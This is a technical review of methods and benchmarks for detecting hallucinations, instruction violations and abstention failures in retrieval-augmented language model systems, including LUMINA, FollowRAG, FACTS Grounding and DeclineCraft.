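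The researchers put each question into two prompts, one with the passage containing the answer and one with an unrelated passage. They also varied the prompt wording and the number and length of the passages. Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B produced 19,731 usable sentences, including some from compressed versions of the models. GPT-4o labelled the sentences, and its labels matched human labels on 268 of 274. The hallucinations occurred naturally, and about 21% of Llama 2 7B's sentences contained one.

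Ridder and Schilling trained small neural network classifiers to recognize hallucinations from the hidden states and other internal values of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The classifiers were 60% to 75% accurate on balanced data, where guessing would score 50%. On RAGTruth, they scored only 50% to 57%. Classifiers trained only on unanswerable questions did much better, reaching almost 100% for Mistral, but they mostly had to recognize whether the model had said "I don't know".

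### LUMINA's results

The table shows AUROC when each model checked its own answers. "Average entropy", a much simpler score, is the model's average uncertainty about each token.

| Test and answering model | LUMINA | ReDeEP | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama 2 7B | 0.765 | 0.727 | 0.696 |
| RAGTruth, Llama 2 13B | 0.857 | 0.806 | 0.768 |
| RAGTruth, Llama 3 8B | 0.745 | 0.750 | 0.707 |
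| RAGTruth, Mistral 7B | 0.769 | 0.762 | 0.761 |
| HalluRAG, Llama 2 7B | 0.915 | 0.677 | 0.910 |
| HalluRAG, Llama 2 13B | 0.917 | 0.765 | 0.783 |
| HalluRAG, Mistral 7B | 0.990 | 0.787 | 0.919 |

Yeh and colleagues claim that LUMINA gains up to 13 points on HalluRAG over earlier methods that measure context and memory. That figure matches its lead on Llama 2 13B over EigenScore, which compares repeated answers instead. LUMINA leads ReDeEP, which does measure context and memory, by 15 to 24 points. On Llama 2 7B, however, average entropy scores within half a point of LUMINA.

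The HalluRAG results also come from very few answers. LUMINA's tests used only the answerable questions, and the published precision figures imply about 79 test answers per model, including 20, 12 and 10 hallucinations respectively. Changing a couple of answers could noticeably change the scores. RAGTruth has 450 test answers per model, and LUMINA's lead there is smaller.

Averaging over the whole answer can also make the detector miss a hallucination when most of the text is faithful. The researchers had GPT-5 classify the causes of 50 missed hallucinations, and it attributed 64% to summaries in which mostly faithful text lowered the score. The detector could miss "return shipping is free" in a long answer about returns for the same reason.

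### ReDeEP and LRP4RAG

ReDeEP introduced separate scores for the use of context and memory. For each attention head, it finds the 10% of context tokens that receive the most attention and compares their average hidden state with that of the token being written. High similarity counts as use of the context. For memory, it applies the logit lens before and after each feed-forward network and measures how much the prediction changes.

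The risk score is a weighted sum of the memory scores minus a weighted sum of the context scores. It uses only selected late layers and "copying heads", which are attention heads that tend to carry tokens forward unchanged. Layers and heads chosen for one model or dataset may not suit another, and LUMINA avoids having to choose them.

In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher average context scores for truthful answers than for hallucinated ones. Sun and colleagues then added noise to the copying heads, or amplified the selected feed-forward networks, as the model processed truthful answers. Both changes lowered the probability of those answers more than the same changes to other parts did. This is better evidence than a correlation that these parts affect whether answers are truthful, though the researchers still call their scores proxies.

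In its creators' tests on RAGTruth, ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.746 for Llama 2 7B and 0.824 for Llama 2 13B. Oblovatny, Kuleshova and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Distances-Based Hallucination Detection in LLMs with RAG*, ran it on Mistral 7B and got 0.54 for RAGTruth's questions and 0.47 for its summaries, about the same as guessing. The 0.762 in the table above also covers data-to-text answers. Those answers contain far more hallucinations, so a score that only distinguished them from answers to the other tasks would have an AUROC well above 0.5, which may explain part of the gap.

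*LRP4RAG* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2024) uses layer-wise relevance propagation to calculate how much each context token contributed to each answer token. The method starts with the model's score for the chosen token and works backwards, dividing that score among the inputs that contributed to it while keeping the total the same at every layer.

One version of LRP4RAG trains a classifier on these contributions. Another uses them to select parts of the context, asks the model which parts matter, and has a language model compare both selections with the answer. LRP4RAG's accuracy was 77.2% on RAGTruth and 76.2% on Dolly-15k, a general question-answering set.

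### Tracing the answer back to whole passages

Contributions from single tokens are noisy, partly because words such as "the" and "however" depend more on grammar than on the source. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, therefore combine them into links between longer pieces of text:

1. Split the context and the answer into fragments, mostly sentences or lines.
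2. Use relevance propagation to calculate how much each earlier token contributed to each answer token.
3. Keep only names, nouns, verbs, negations and similar words.
4. Link each answer fragment to the context fragments and earlier answer fragments that contributed most to it.
5. Give each answer fragment and its linked fragments to AlignScore, a small text-comparison model trained further for this task.
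6. Flag the answer if the share of faulty fragments exceeds a chosen threshold.

The researchers observed that hallucinated fragments tend to depend more on the model's earlier words and less on the context. In the free-shipping answer, "return shipping is free" might depend mainly on the preceding words about returns.

On RAGTruth, the method had an F1 of 76.6% for Llama 2 7B and 81.8% for Llama 2 13B, compared with 73.5% and 75.9% for LRP4RAG. But AlignScore makes the final decision from text, and the internal measurements are used only to select that text. The main comparison does not include AlignScore alone, so it cannot show how much the links help. Calculating the links is also slow because it requires an extra backward pass for every generated token.

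### Having another model read the answer

These methods need access to a model's internal values, which companies such as OpenAI do not provide for their commercial models. One solution is to give the source, question and finished answer to a separate open model and measure its activity instead. LUMINA can work this way too. In its creators' tests, the model that wrote the answer was not always the best one to check it.

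Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, built a detector for this purpose that calculates 18 kinds of signal, including how much each attention head attends to the source and how strongly the feed-forward networks respond. Four classifiers process the signals, and a final classifier combines their outputs into a risk score. One signal is the score from HHEM, Vectara's text-comparison detector, so the system does not rely only on internal activity.

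Singh and colleagues tried seven reading models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each model's best AUROC on RAGTruth was between 0.814 and 0.837. Llama 3B beat Llama 8B, with an AUROC of 0.822 against 0.819 and an F1 of 69.8% against 68.7%. This gap could easily be due to chance, and the researchers give no confidence interval, though they call the result striking. On LLM-AggreFact, which they did not use for training, Llama 8B did better, with a balanced accuracy of 68.6% against 67.1%. The results support using a small reader to save money, but not the idea that a smaller one is better.

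On LLM-AggreFact, all seven readers did worse than MiniCheck, a text-comparison model that scored 75.0%. The researchers attribute this to source length, because they had cut their training sources to 1,200 characters, while those in LLM-AggreFact averaged about 3,000.

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) uses a simpler method. An "observer" model reads the context, question and answer without generating text. The detector averages the hidden states of the answer's tokens at a middle layer and applies logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum and converts it into a probability. The researchers fitted the weights to RAGTruth's 15,090 labelled training answers. AUROC on the test answers ranged from 0.879 with a 3B observer to 0.894 with a 14B one.

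When prompted directly to judge whether the answer contained anything unsupported, the same observers achieved AUROCs of only 0.418 to 0.728. The hidden states therefore contained information missing from the direct replies. However, Rathmayr and colleagues tried only one prompt and did not adapt it to each model, so better wording might narrow the gap.

They do not claim to beat LUMINA, because they took its AUROC of 0.857 to be for answers by GPT-4 and ChatGPT. In LUMINA's results, that figure is for Llama 2 13B. The next table compares LUMINA with the 14B-observer version of the probe for each answering model. The published hallucination rates match, so both methods were probably tested on the same answers.

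| Answers written by | LUMINA | Grounding Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.765 | 0.842 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.857 | 0.916 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.769 | 0.886 |

The probe had the advantage of training on thousands of labelled answers, including some from the same three models. Leaving one model's answers out of training changed AUROC by no more than about 0.02, but all the answers came from 2023 models. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which hallucinated in only about 10% of the test answers, the probe's F1 at the standard threshold was about 40%.

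The observer did not generate the answer, so its hidden states cannot show which words came from the answering model's memory. The probe still detects hallucination well without this information, so it must rely on how well the answer fits the source, or on other features of the text that accompany hallucination. Length is one such feature, but the probe's AUROC fell only from 0.894 to 0.881 when the researchers compared answers of similar length.

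### Does memory use show that a claim is unsupported?

Where a model gets a word doesn't determine whether the retrieved text supports it. Many shops allow 30 days for returns, so a model might write "30 days" from memory, and the answer would still be faithful if the policy also says 30. A model can also use the policy incorrectly, as in the 5-day answer, which took its number from the sentence about refunds.

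LUMINA's context score would probably treat four claims as follows. "Changes" means the prediction would change a lot if an unrelated passage replaced the policy.

| Claim | Prediction | Supported? | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "30 days", learned only from the policy | Changes | Yes | Correctly lowers the risk |
| "30 days", also remembered | Changes little | Yes | Possible false alarm |
| "Return shipping is free", remembered | Changes little | No | Correctly raises the risk |
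| "5 days to return", misread from the policy | Changes | No | Possible miss |

One of ReDeEP's experiments suggests that remembered facts may cause fewer false alarms than this reasoning implies. Sun and colleagues compared hallucinated answers with truthful ones for which Llama 2 7B had already learned the answer. In the truthful cases, the copying heads used the context more and the feed-forward networks added less from memory. But these results are averages, so they don't show how often an individual claim that is both remembered and supported by the context would cause a false alarm.

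HalluRAG cannot settle the question, because its facts are too new for the models to have learned. An answer from memory is therefore almost certainly unsupported, which may be one reason LUMINA scores higher on HalluRAG than on RAGTruth. A better test would use facts that the model knows and the source also contains, but Yeh and colleagues do not report one.

The link between memory and error can also change with the documents. When Singh and colleagues moved from short sources to longer ones, the signal based on feed-forward activity reversed direction, and stronger activity no longer indicated hallucination. A model can also draw on the right passage and still answer incorrectly. In an example from Hu, He and colleagues, relevance propagation showed that the model had relied on the passage naming California's two oldest schools, yet its answer was wrong.

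LUMINA raised false alarms when some models correctly said that the retrieved passages did not answer the question, because these replies had high memory scores and low context scores. This matters for any shop with an incomplete policy, since the sound answer could be penalized for stating that "the policy does not cover who pays for return shipping."

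## Testing whether answers obey the prompt

To find an instruction violation, a detector needs the prompt's instructions and a way to decide whether the answer followed each one. Comparing the shop's answer with its sources would not reveal the missing citation, nor would measuring the answering model's internal activity.

### What code can check and what needs judgement

A company's chatbot usually gets both measurable and vague instructions. The table shows some of the instructions that Tripathi and colleagues gave to an IT support chatbot.

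| Instruction | What can check it |
|---|---|
| Use no more than four sentences and 100 words | Code |
| Reply in JSON and list the IDs of the passages used | Code |
| Briefly explain any acronym | Code finds the acronym, but a reader must judge the explanation |
| Refuse requests outside IT support with a set sentence | Code finds the sentence, but a reader must judge whether the request was outside IT support |
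| Begin with an empathetic acknowledgment | A reader |
| Answer the exact question without making assumptions | A reader |

Code can check rules on length, format and keywords, and it can also run the citation checks described earlier. Rules on tone and scope, and most rules on procedure, have to be judged by a person or an LLM.

The refusal rule is harder to classify because it applies only under a condition. Code can easily confirm that a reply contains the set sentence. But if the user had asked an IT question, the refusal would itself be a violation, and code that looks only for the sentence would still pass it. Many instructions in company prompts are also conditional, such as forwarding a complaint to a human or asking a question when the request is unclear.

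### IFEval

IFEval, released in 2023, tests instruction-following with code alone. *Toward General Instruction-Following Alignment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Dong, Song et al., 2024) describes it as having more than 500 prompts and 25 types of instruction, each with a simple program that checks whether a reply complies.

It reports results in two ways. The instruction-level score is the share of all instructions that the model followed, and the prompt-level score is the share of prompts in which it followed every instruction. If a model follows two of the three instructions in one prompt and the only instruction in another, its instruction-level score is 75% and its prompt-level score is 50%.

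Each score also has a strict and a loose version. Strict scoring tests the reply as the model wrote it. Loose scoring first removes common additions such as bold type, an opening like "Sure, here it is:" or a closing like "Hope it helps." The loose version is fairer if a person will read the reply. If another program will read it, strict scoring is the better guide, because an opening phrase before JSON output could make the reply unusable.

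IFEval's prompts contain no retrieved passages, so a good score doesn't show that a model will still follow instructions when its prompt is full of documents.

### FollowRAG adds instructions to RAG questions

Dong and colleagues built FollowRAG to test whether answers follow the instructions in a prompt. It has about 2,800 prompts based on questions from four public datasets. Each prompt contains retrieved passages, a question and one to four instructions. GPT-4o varied the wording of the instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo combined them with the question in a natural paragraph.

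The instructions are of 22 types, all of which code can check.

| Category | What the instructions control |
|---|---|
| Keywords | Words to include, avoid or use a certain number of times |
| Length | Number of words, sentences or paragraphs |
| Format | JSON, quotation marks, commas, output language, repeating the question |
| Structure | A title, sections, highlighted parts, bullet points, placeholders |
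| Letter case | All capitals, all lowercase, number of capitalized words |
| Position | The first word of a paragraph, a postscript, the closing phrase |

None of the 22 requires a citation or an answer based only on the passages, so a model could score 100% for instruction-following while ignoring the retrieved context.

FollowRAG scores the content of the answer separately. GPT-4o compares it with a reference answer and gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for a partly correct one and 0 for a wrong one. On 90 answers, GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.96 with a human annotator's. Under the grading prompt, GPT-4o must not deduct points for extra information, so the content score does not measure faithfulness. If a customer asked only how long they had to return an order, the free-shipping answer would get full marks.

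Two of the published examples show why the separate scores are useful. One question asks which infamous character became Pope Alexander VI. The prompt requires quotation marks around the whole reply and fewer than four uses of "Borgia". One model answered with the title of a film, *The Devil's Advocate*. The reply got 0 for content but 0.5 for instructions, since it never mentioned Borgia and so stayed within the limit. In the other example, a model got 1 for content by correctly listing the Dallas Cowboys' colors, but it used capital letters when the prompt required lowercase.

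### Training that raised one score and lowered the other

Dong and colleagues fine-tuned four small open models in a common way, on a mixture of chatbot conversations and questions with retrieved passages. This raised all four models' instruction-level scores on IFEval. Mistral 7B, for example, improved from 27.0% to 45.7%. But on the FollowRAG prompts based on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, Mistral 7B's score fell from 25.7% to 21.0%.

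The next table gives the loose instruction-level scores over all of FollowRAG. VIF-RAG is the team's own training method.

| Model | Before training | After ordinary training | After VIF-RAG training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 15% | 42% |
| Mistral 7B | 26% | 19% | 47% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 28% | 15% | 36% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 33% | 20% | 39% |

Ordinary training lowered compliance in three of the four models, while their answers became more accurate. Mistral's content score doubled from 29% to 58%.

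Dong and colleagues conclude that instruction-following learned from general data often fails to carry over to RAG. But the models may instead have learned to answer briefly whenever a prompt contained passages, because the training questions with retrieved passages came from datasets whose reference answers are often just a name or a phrase. For example, when the prompt about the Cowboys' colors required JSON, the ordinarily trained Mistral replied "Royal blue". The experiment doesn't include a model trained on the conversations alone, which would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

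A second experiment is better evidence that the passages themselves reduce compliance, because it varies only the number of passages. Adding one passage to the prompt lowered the compliance of the ordinarily trained models by more than 6%. With ten passages, the larger Qwen model's compliance fell by more than 10%. The compliance of the models trained with VIF-RAG fell by less than 3% with the first passage and then stayed fairly steady.

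### How VIF-RAG checks its own training data

VIF-RAG produces training examples that follow their instructions, and it uses code to make sure they do:

1. A person writes 60 basic instructions.
2. Software combines some of them into longer ones, and GPT-4 Turbo scores each combination for consistency. The method discards those that score below 8 out of 10.
3. GPT-4 Turbo rewrites the instructions in many different ways. For each one, it also writes several checking programs and several test replies.
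4. The method runs every program on every test reply. It keeps the instruction if at least one program is right about more than half of the replies, and at least one reply gets the right verdict from more than half of the programs.
5. GPT-4 Turbo writes answers to questions that include the instructions. The checking programs reject the answers that fail, and another consistency check removes questions that clash with their instructions, such as a request for a biography in under ten words.

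The resulting set has more than 100,000 examples. Without the code checks, Mistral's instruction score on the Natural Questions prompts was about eight points lower.

The third and fourth steps would also help an operator detect violations, because they turn an instruction written in plain English into a program that checks it. The program can still be wrong, because the same model writes both the programs and the test replies. If the model misreads an instruction, both can contain the same mistake and agree with each other.

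The choice between strict and loose scoring also affects which trained model ranks higher. With VIF-RAG, Mistral beats Llama under loose scoring (47.4% to 42.1%) but loses to it under strict scoring (35.9% to 41.2%), presumably because Mistral adds more of the opening phrases and formatting that loose scoring removes.

### Business instructions and an LLM judge

*The Instruction Gap* (Tripathi et al., December 2025) covers tone, scope and procedure, which FollowRAG leaves out. Its 600 queries come from an internal benchmark at Yellow.ai, the supplier of business chatbots where Tripathi and colleagues work.

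The researchers wrote instructions for five chatbot personas: support agents for IT, teachers, products and tech, and an agent for a service platform. The teachers' agent must put each step on its own line and begin it with a verb. The product agent must sound enthusiastic, write in HTML and never suggest contacting support. All five personas share a second set of instructions, which requires the model to use only the supplied passages, reply in JSON and list the passages it used.

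Some of these instructions conflict. The IT persona must answer out-of-scope requests with "Sorry, I can't help you with that," but the shared instructions give a different fixed apology, so a model can't follow both. This conflict in the prompt may have caused some of the violations.

Claude Sonnet 4 does all the checking for the violation count, although the paper calls the count "rule-based". Given the instructions, the question and the answer, the model must identify every rule that applies to the question, including implied ones, and list each violation with a reason. An LLM judge may count the same fault as one violation on one run and two on the next. Checking the word and sentence limits with code would have made at least that part of the count repeatable.

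Tripathi and colleagues say they chose Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge because it showed "strong alignment" with human evaluators on part of the data. They give no agreement rate and don't say how many answers the people checked. They cite earlier research on the LLMBar benchmark, which found that engaging answers can distract LLM judges from violations. Claude Sonnet 4 was also one of the models tested, and it came third.

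The totals are hard to interpret because they combine all four types of violation (scope, format, tone and procedure) without separate figures for each. A chatbot that never ends with a required follow-up question could have the same total as one that sometimes fails to refuse dangerous requests.

### Evidence that the two failures are separate

A second prompt has the judge label each answer as correct, hallucinated or an abstention. The table lists all 13 configurations, from fewest violations to most. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

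| Model | Violations | Correct | Hallucinated | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 660 | 88% | 3% | 9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 700 | 88% | 4% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 731 | 86% | 4% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 756 | 85% | 4% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 | 782 | 87% | 7% | 5% |
| o4-mini | 812 | 78% | 5% | 16% |
| GPT-5 nano | 848 | 87% | 6% | 7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1,061 | 83% | 9% | 7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1,077 | 86% | 8% | 5% |
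| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 1,094 | 82% | 3% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 1,121 | 80% | 5% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,202 | 81% | 8% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1,330 | 76% | 8% | 16% |

The clearest contrast is between Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking and GPT-4.1. Gemini committed 1,094 violations and hallucinated in 3% of its answers, while GPT-4.1 committed 782 violations but hallucinated in 7%. An operator would therefore pick GPT-4.1 to minimize violations but Gemini to minimize hallucinations. The hallucination rates correspond to about 18 and 42 answers out of 600, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

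In the paper's table, Gemini's hallucination rate falls from 8% to 3% with thinking, but in the text it falls by 1%. The table is probably right, because its three percentages for Gemini with thinking add up to exactly 100%. If the text were right, Gemini's rate would be 7%, the same as GPT-4.1's, and Gemini would still have 312 more violations.

By the table's figures, thinking reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's hallucinations by more than half but its instruction violations by only 9%. It also roughly quadrupled the cost and response time. Some of the drop in hallucinations came from the model abstaining more often.

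Models that violate the prompt more often also tend to hallucinate more, with a correlation of about 0.6 across the 13 configurations. But the correlation is too weak for one measure to replace the other. DeepSeek R1, for example, committed almost as many violations as Gemini with thinking but hallucinated three times as often.

The judge's prompts help keep the violation and accuracy counts separate. The prompt for finding violations doesn't include the retrieved passages, so the judge can't reliably detect when an answer goes beyond them. The prompt for labelling accuracy includes the passages but not the instructions, so most of GPT-5's answers could be labelled correct despite its 660 violations.

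Newer models have superseded those in all 13 configurations, so the table doesn't show which model to choose today. It is still useful evidence that one score can't measure both failures.

### FACTS Grounding combines both checks

FACTS Grounding, a public benchmark from Google, does combine them in one score. It has 1,719 prompts, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request from a user and a separate instruction to answer only from the document. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, describe how LLM judges test each response in two ways:

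- **Eligibility:** does the response adequately address the user's request?
- **Grounding:** does the document support every claim that needs support?

A response must pass both to count as accurate. The eligibility check exists to catch evasive answers.

To assess eligibility, the judge receives the response alongside a baseline response. It lists the instructions in the request, ranks them by importance and rates the response as having no problems, minor problems or major problems. The original version used three judges and disqualified a response only if all three found major problems.

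This is a very lenient test. The published error rates imply that people marked 150 of 450 trial responses as ineligible, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 56 of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro 39 and GPT-4o 29. Since all three models must agree to disqualify a response, the combined check could catch at most 29 of the 150. Jacovi and colleagues say they required agreement so that the benchmark would focus on grounding and remove only the worst responses. Disqualification lowered the average scores of the nine models they tested by 0.4 to 2.9 points and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

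The eligibility check tests whether a response answers the user's question, but it misses violations of the operator's instructions. The team gave the judges only the user's request, without the rest of the prompt, because each judge agreed better with people that way. In one of the benchmark's examples, the user asks which famous economists a document mentions, and a separate instruction requires headed sections with exactly three bullet points each. A judge given only the question can't check whether the response follows that format.

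The wording of the judge's prompt made a large difference to grounding checks. When Jacovi and colleagues asked for a single verdict on the whole response, the three judges missed between 73% and 95% of the ungrounded responses in another trial set. With the prompts the team chose, which make the judge label each sentence, the judges missed between 32% and 56%.

### The current version and its results

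Google DeepMind (2025) announced a suite of four benchmarks in December 2025 that includes FACTS Grounding v2. Kaggle, Google's data science platform, holds the private half of the questions and runs the tests. Cheng and colleagues kept the original prompts but replaced the three judges with two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. A response counts as inaccurate if it fails either the grounding check or the eligibility check.

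These were the top five of the 15 models in the December 2025 results:

| Model | Grounding score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% |

Newer models did not always score higher. Gemini 3 Pro scored five points below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, almost 20 points below GPT-5. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

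The best score on the original version was 83.6%, but GPT-5 as a judge flags far more responses than the judges it replaced, so the decline doesn't mean that models have become less faithful. The gaps between second, third and fourth place are smaller than the margin of error of about two points. The two judges placed second and third, and Jacovi and colleagues had found that models rate their own responses about 3% higher on average than other models' responses.

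A single score also combines different kinds of failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2% means that about a quarter of its responses failed, but an operator can't tell how many were unsupported and how many were evasive. The next table shows how the two checks should treat the shop's answers, plus an evasive one.

| Answer | Grounded? | Addresses the request? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-shipping answer | No | Yes | Correctly rejected |
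| 60-day answer | No | Yes | Correctly rejected |
| Uncited answer | Yes | Yes | Instruction violation missed |
| "Our policy sets a time limit for returns." | Yes | No | Correctly rejected |
| Sound answer | Yes | Uncertain | Should be accepted |

The sound answer is that the policy does not cover who pays for return shipping. A judge given the customer's question but not the policy can't tell whether this is a justified abstention or an excuse for not answering.

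## Questions the retrieved documents cannot answer

Suppose a customer asks the shop only who pays for return shipping. The returns policy doesn't cover this, so only an abstention passes. Any substantive reply, even a true one, would be both a hallucination and an instruction violation, like the free-shipping answer.

Questions that the documents cannot answer make testing simpler. A tester who knows that the answer is missing only has to decide whether the reply is an answer or an abstention, without checking claims against passages. This works only for prepared questions, because in a live system nobody knows in advance which questions the documents can answer.

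### Building a test

The simplest way to make an unanswerable question is to take an answerable one and remove its evidence. *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) does this with 54 questions about fictional companies, products and people, so models could not answer them from training. It keeps related documents that don't contain the answer. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to edit questions and passages in 176 ways, such as removing a needed fact or adding a contradictory one.

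Another method is to have models search an out-of-date copy of the documents. In *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), models search the wiki of the video game Minecraft as it stood on 31 March 2025, and 300 unanswerable questions are about features that only later pages describe. The test also has 700 answerable questions, because without them a system that refused every question would get a perfect score.

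### Penalties for wrong answers

Ordinary accuracy gives a wrong answer and an abstention the same score, 0, so guessing can only help. Some tests therefore give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −k for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

p − k(1 − p)

Answering is better than abstaining when p, the probability that the answer is right, is greater than k / (k + 1), where k is the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1, a model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 4, the threshold is 80%.

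Suppose two systems each get 100 questions. System A answers all of them, 90 correctly and 10 wrongly. System B answers 80 correctly and 2 wrongly, and abstains on 18.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 80 |
| 1 | 80 | 78 |
| 4 | 50 | 72 |

System A scores higher with a penalty of 0 or 1, but System B scores higher with a penalty of 4. The right penalty depends on how much a wrong answer harms the operator compared with an unhelpful one.

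A penalty for wrong answers can also reward declining almost everything. The 2024 CRAG contest gave 1 point for a perfect answer, 0.5 for an acceptable one, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong one. In *Honest AI*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 3 8B with retrieval averaged −0.32 on 100 finance questions, below the 0 it would have scored by refusing them all. They then replaced most kinds of answer in a training set with "i don't know" and trained a Llama 2 model on it. That model scored 0.096 in the contest's test and ranked first in one task for questions with false premises.

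### Three commercial products and 18 missing answers

Do Rosario and colleagues used a penalty of 4 to compare RAG products from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai, which employs them. The products ran on GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, respectively. The researchers collected one web document for each of 1,000 short factual questions, gave all three products the same collection, and asked every question three times.

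When the researchers checked the collection, they found that it had no answer to 18 of their questions. They had not planned these gaps, but they kept them as a test. Each product got each of these questions three times, for a total of 54 trials, and any answer counted as wrong, even if it was true.

| Product | Answers in the 54 trials | True answers among them | Accuracy on all questions | Abstentions on all questions | Score with a penalty of 4 |
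|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 | 6 | 94.8% | 3.3% | 0.862 |
| Gemini | 53 | 33 | 96.8% | 0.2% | 0.793 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 9 | 6 | 86.6% | 11.1% | 0.767 |

Gemini differs from the other two by far too much to be due to chance. The difference between 12 and 9 means little, because it amounts to four questions against three.

Gemini has the highest accuracy, but OpenAI's product leads once wrong answers carry a penalty. With a penalty of 9, CustomGPT.ai also overtakes Gemini, by 0.645 to 0.588, but only because true answers to the 18 questions count as wrong. Gemini gave 33 such answers, and scoring each as −9 instead of 1 lowers its average by a total of 0.11. Without this rule, Gemini would stay ahead of CustomGPT.ai by 0.698 to 0.665. The rule makes sense in a test of faithfulness, but it benefits the researchers' own product.

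The prompts for OpenAI's and Google's products included an instruction to decline when the documents had no answer. CustomGPT.ai's platform could not take this instruction, yet its product declined most often.

Three LLM judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, graded the attempted answers without knowing which product wrote them. They were unanimous on 98.9% of 11,080 gradings. That is good evidence for the accuracy figures, but not for the counts of 53, 12 and 9, because a smaller model, GPT-5.4 nano, decided whether each reply was an answer or an abstention, and the paper gives no error rate for it. The paper also reports Gemini's abstentions as 2 in one place and 4 in another, while 0.2% of 3,000 would be 6. The main contrast holds with any of these numbers because all three are tiny.

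### Is the cause a policy on when to decline?

Do Rosario and colleagues argue that hallucination in these products comes mainly from how they are configured to decide whether to answer when retrieval finds little, not from a defect in how the model generates text. CustomGPT.ai's product declined to answer questions that the collection could answer 289 times, and in 258 of those cases its search had returned no citations. Gemini's search attached passages to nearly every request, and Gemini almost always answered.

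This explains the false answers to the 18 questions better than the rest. Gemini gave 20 false answers in the 54 trials of those questions and 70 on the other questions, while CustomGPT.ai gave 3 and 64. Most false answers therefore concerned facts that the collection contained, and at least 98% of those answers had sources attached. The paper ranks answering from memory as the most frequent failure, which is true only of its rate within the 54 trials.

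An attached source may not contain the answer. When the researchers checked the passages in pilot runs, they found that in a third of the CustomGPT.ai product's failures, the retrieved context contained the answer but the product answered wrongly or declined. A stricter policy would not help a model read a passage correctly, and it would cause more needless refusals.

The evidence also does not fully support the word "configured". OpenAI's and Google's products had the same instruction to decline, so the instruction cannot explain why one answered 12 times and the other 53. The models, their training and the search software all differed.

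*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) reports a cleaner experiment on three small models, in which only the instruction changed. When the passages lacked the answer, Phi-4-mini answered 26.7% of the questions from one dataset without an instruction to abstain, and 1.0% with it. The other two models rarely answered in either case, perhaps because the required reply format always offered "abstain" as an option. The instruction also reduced the share of questions the models answered when the evidence was good, from 91.7% to 79.3%, although just over half of the lost answers had been wrong.

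Setiawan also edited passages to support a wrong answer. Despite the instruction, the models answered 41.6% of these questions, and 63% of their answers repeated the planted error. Those answers are false but faithful to the edited passages, so a faithfulness detector should pass them.

Instructions seem to help less with realistic business prompts. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 227 questions whose retrieved documents were related but insufficient. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, declined to answer only 42.7% of the time, and the worst declined 6.6% of the time. Some prompts had explicit rules for handling gaps or conflicts in the documents, but the rules made a statistically significant difference for only two models. The prompts with rules contained different questions from those without, so this evidence is weaker than Setiawan's.

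### Denials and hedges

Some replies are neither clear answers nor clear abstentions. One DeclineCraft question is how many armor points copper horse armor gives. The correct answer is 4, but the available wiki pages predate the item.

| Model | Reply | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | The context does not contain the answer | Abstention |
| Qwen3 32B | The item is not recognized in the game, so it gives 0 points | Denial |
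| Llama 3.3 70B, without retrieval | It gives 8 points | Invented answer |

When the retrieved documents don't address a question, a denial is an unsupported claim, even if it looks cautious. If a returns policy never mentions prepaid labels, "The policy does not mention prepaid labels" is faithful to it, but "we do not offer prepaid labels" is not. Thakur and colleagues count only the first type of reply, an abstention, as correct. Their LLM judge, which sorted replies into these types, matched the majority of three human annotators on 96% of 70 replies.

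On average, the 27 models, some tested both with and without extended reasoning, correctly abstained 17.1% of the time without retrieval and 56.4% with one search. Allowing up to two more searches lowered this rate to 46.4% and barely changed accuracy on the answerable questions (68.5% to 69.3%). Extra searches can turn up similar-looking material. For example, GPT-OSS 120B first abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, then searched again and answered from a passage about Magma Cubes. The prompts did not warn the models that the game might have newer items, and a warning might have prevented some denials.

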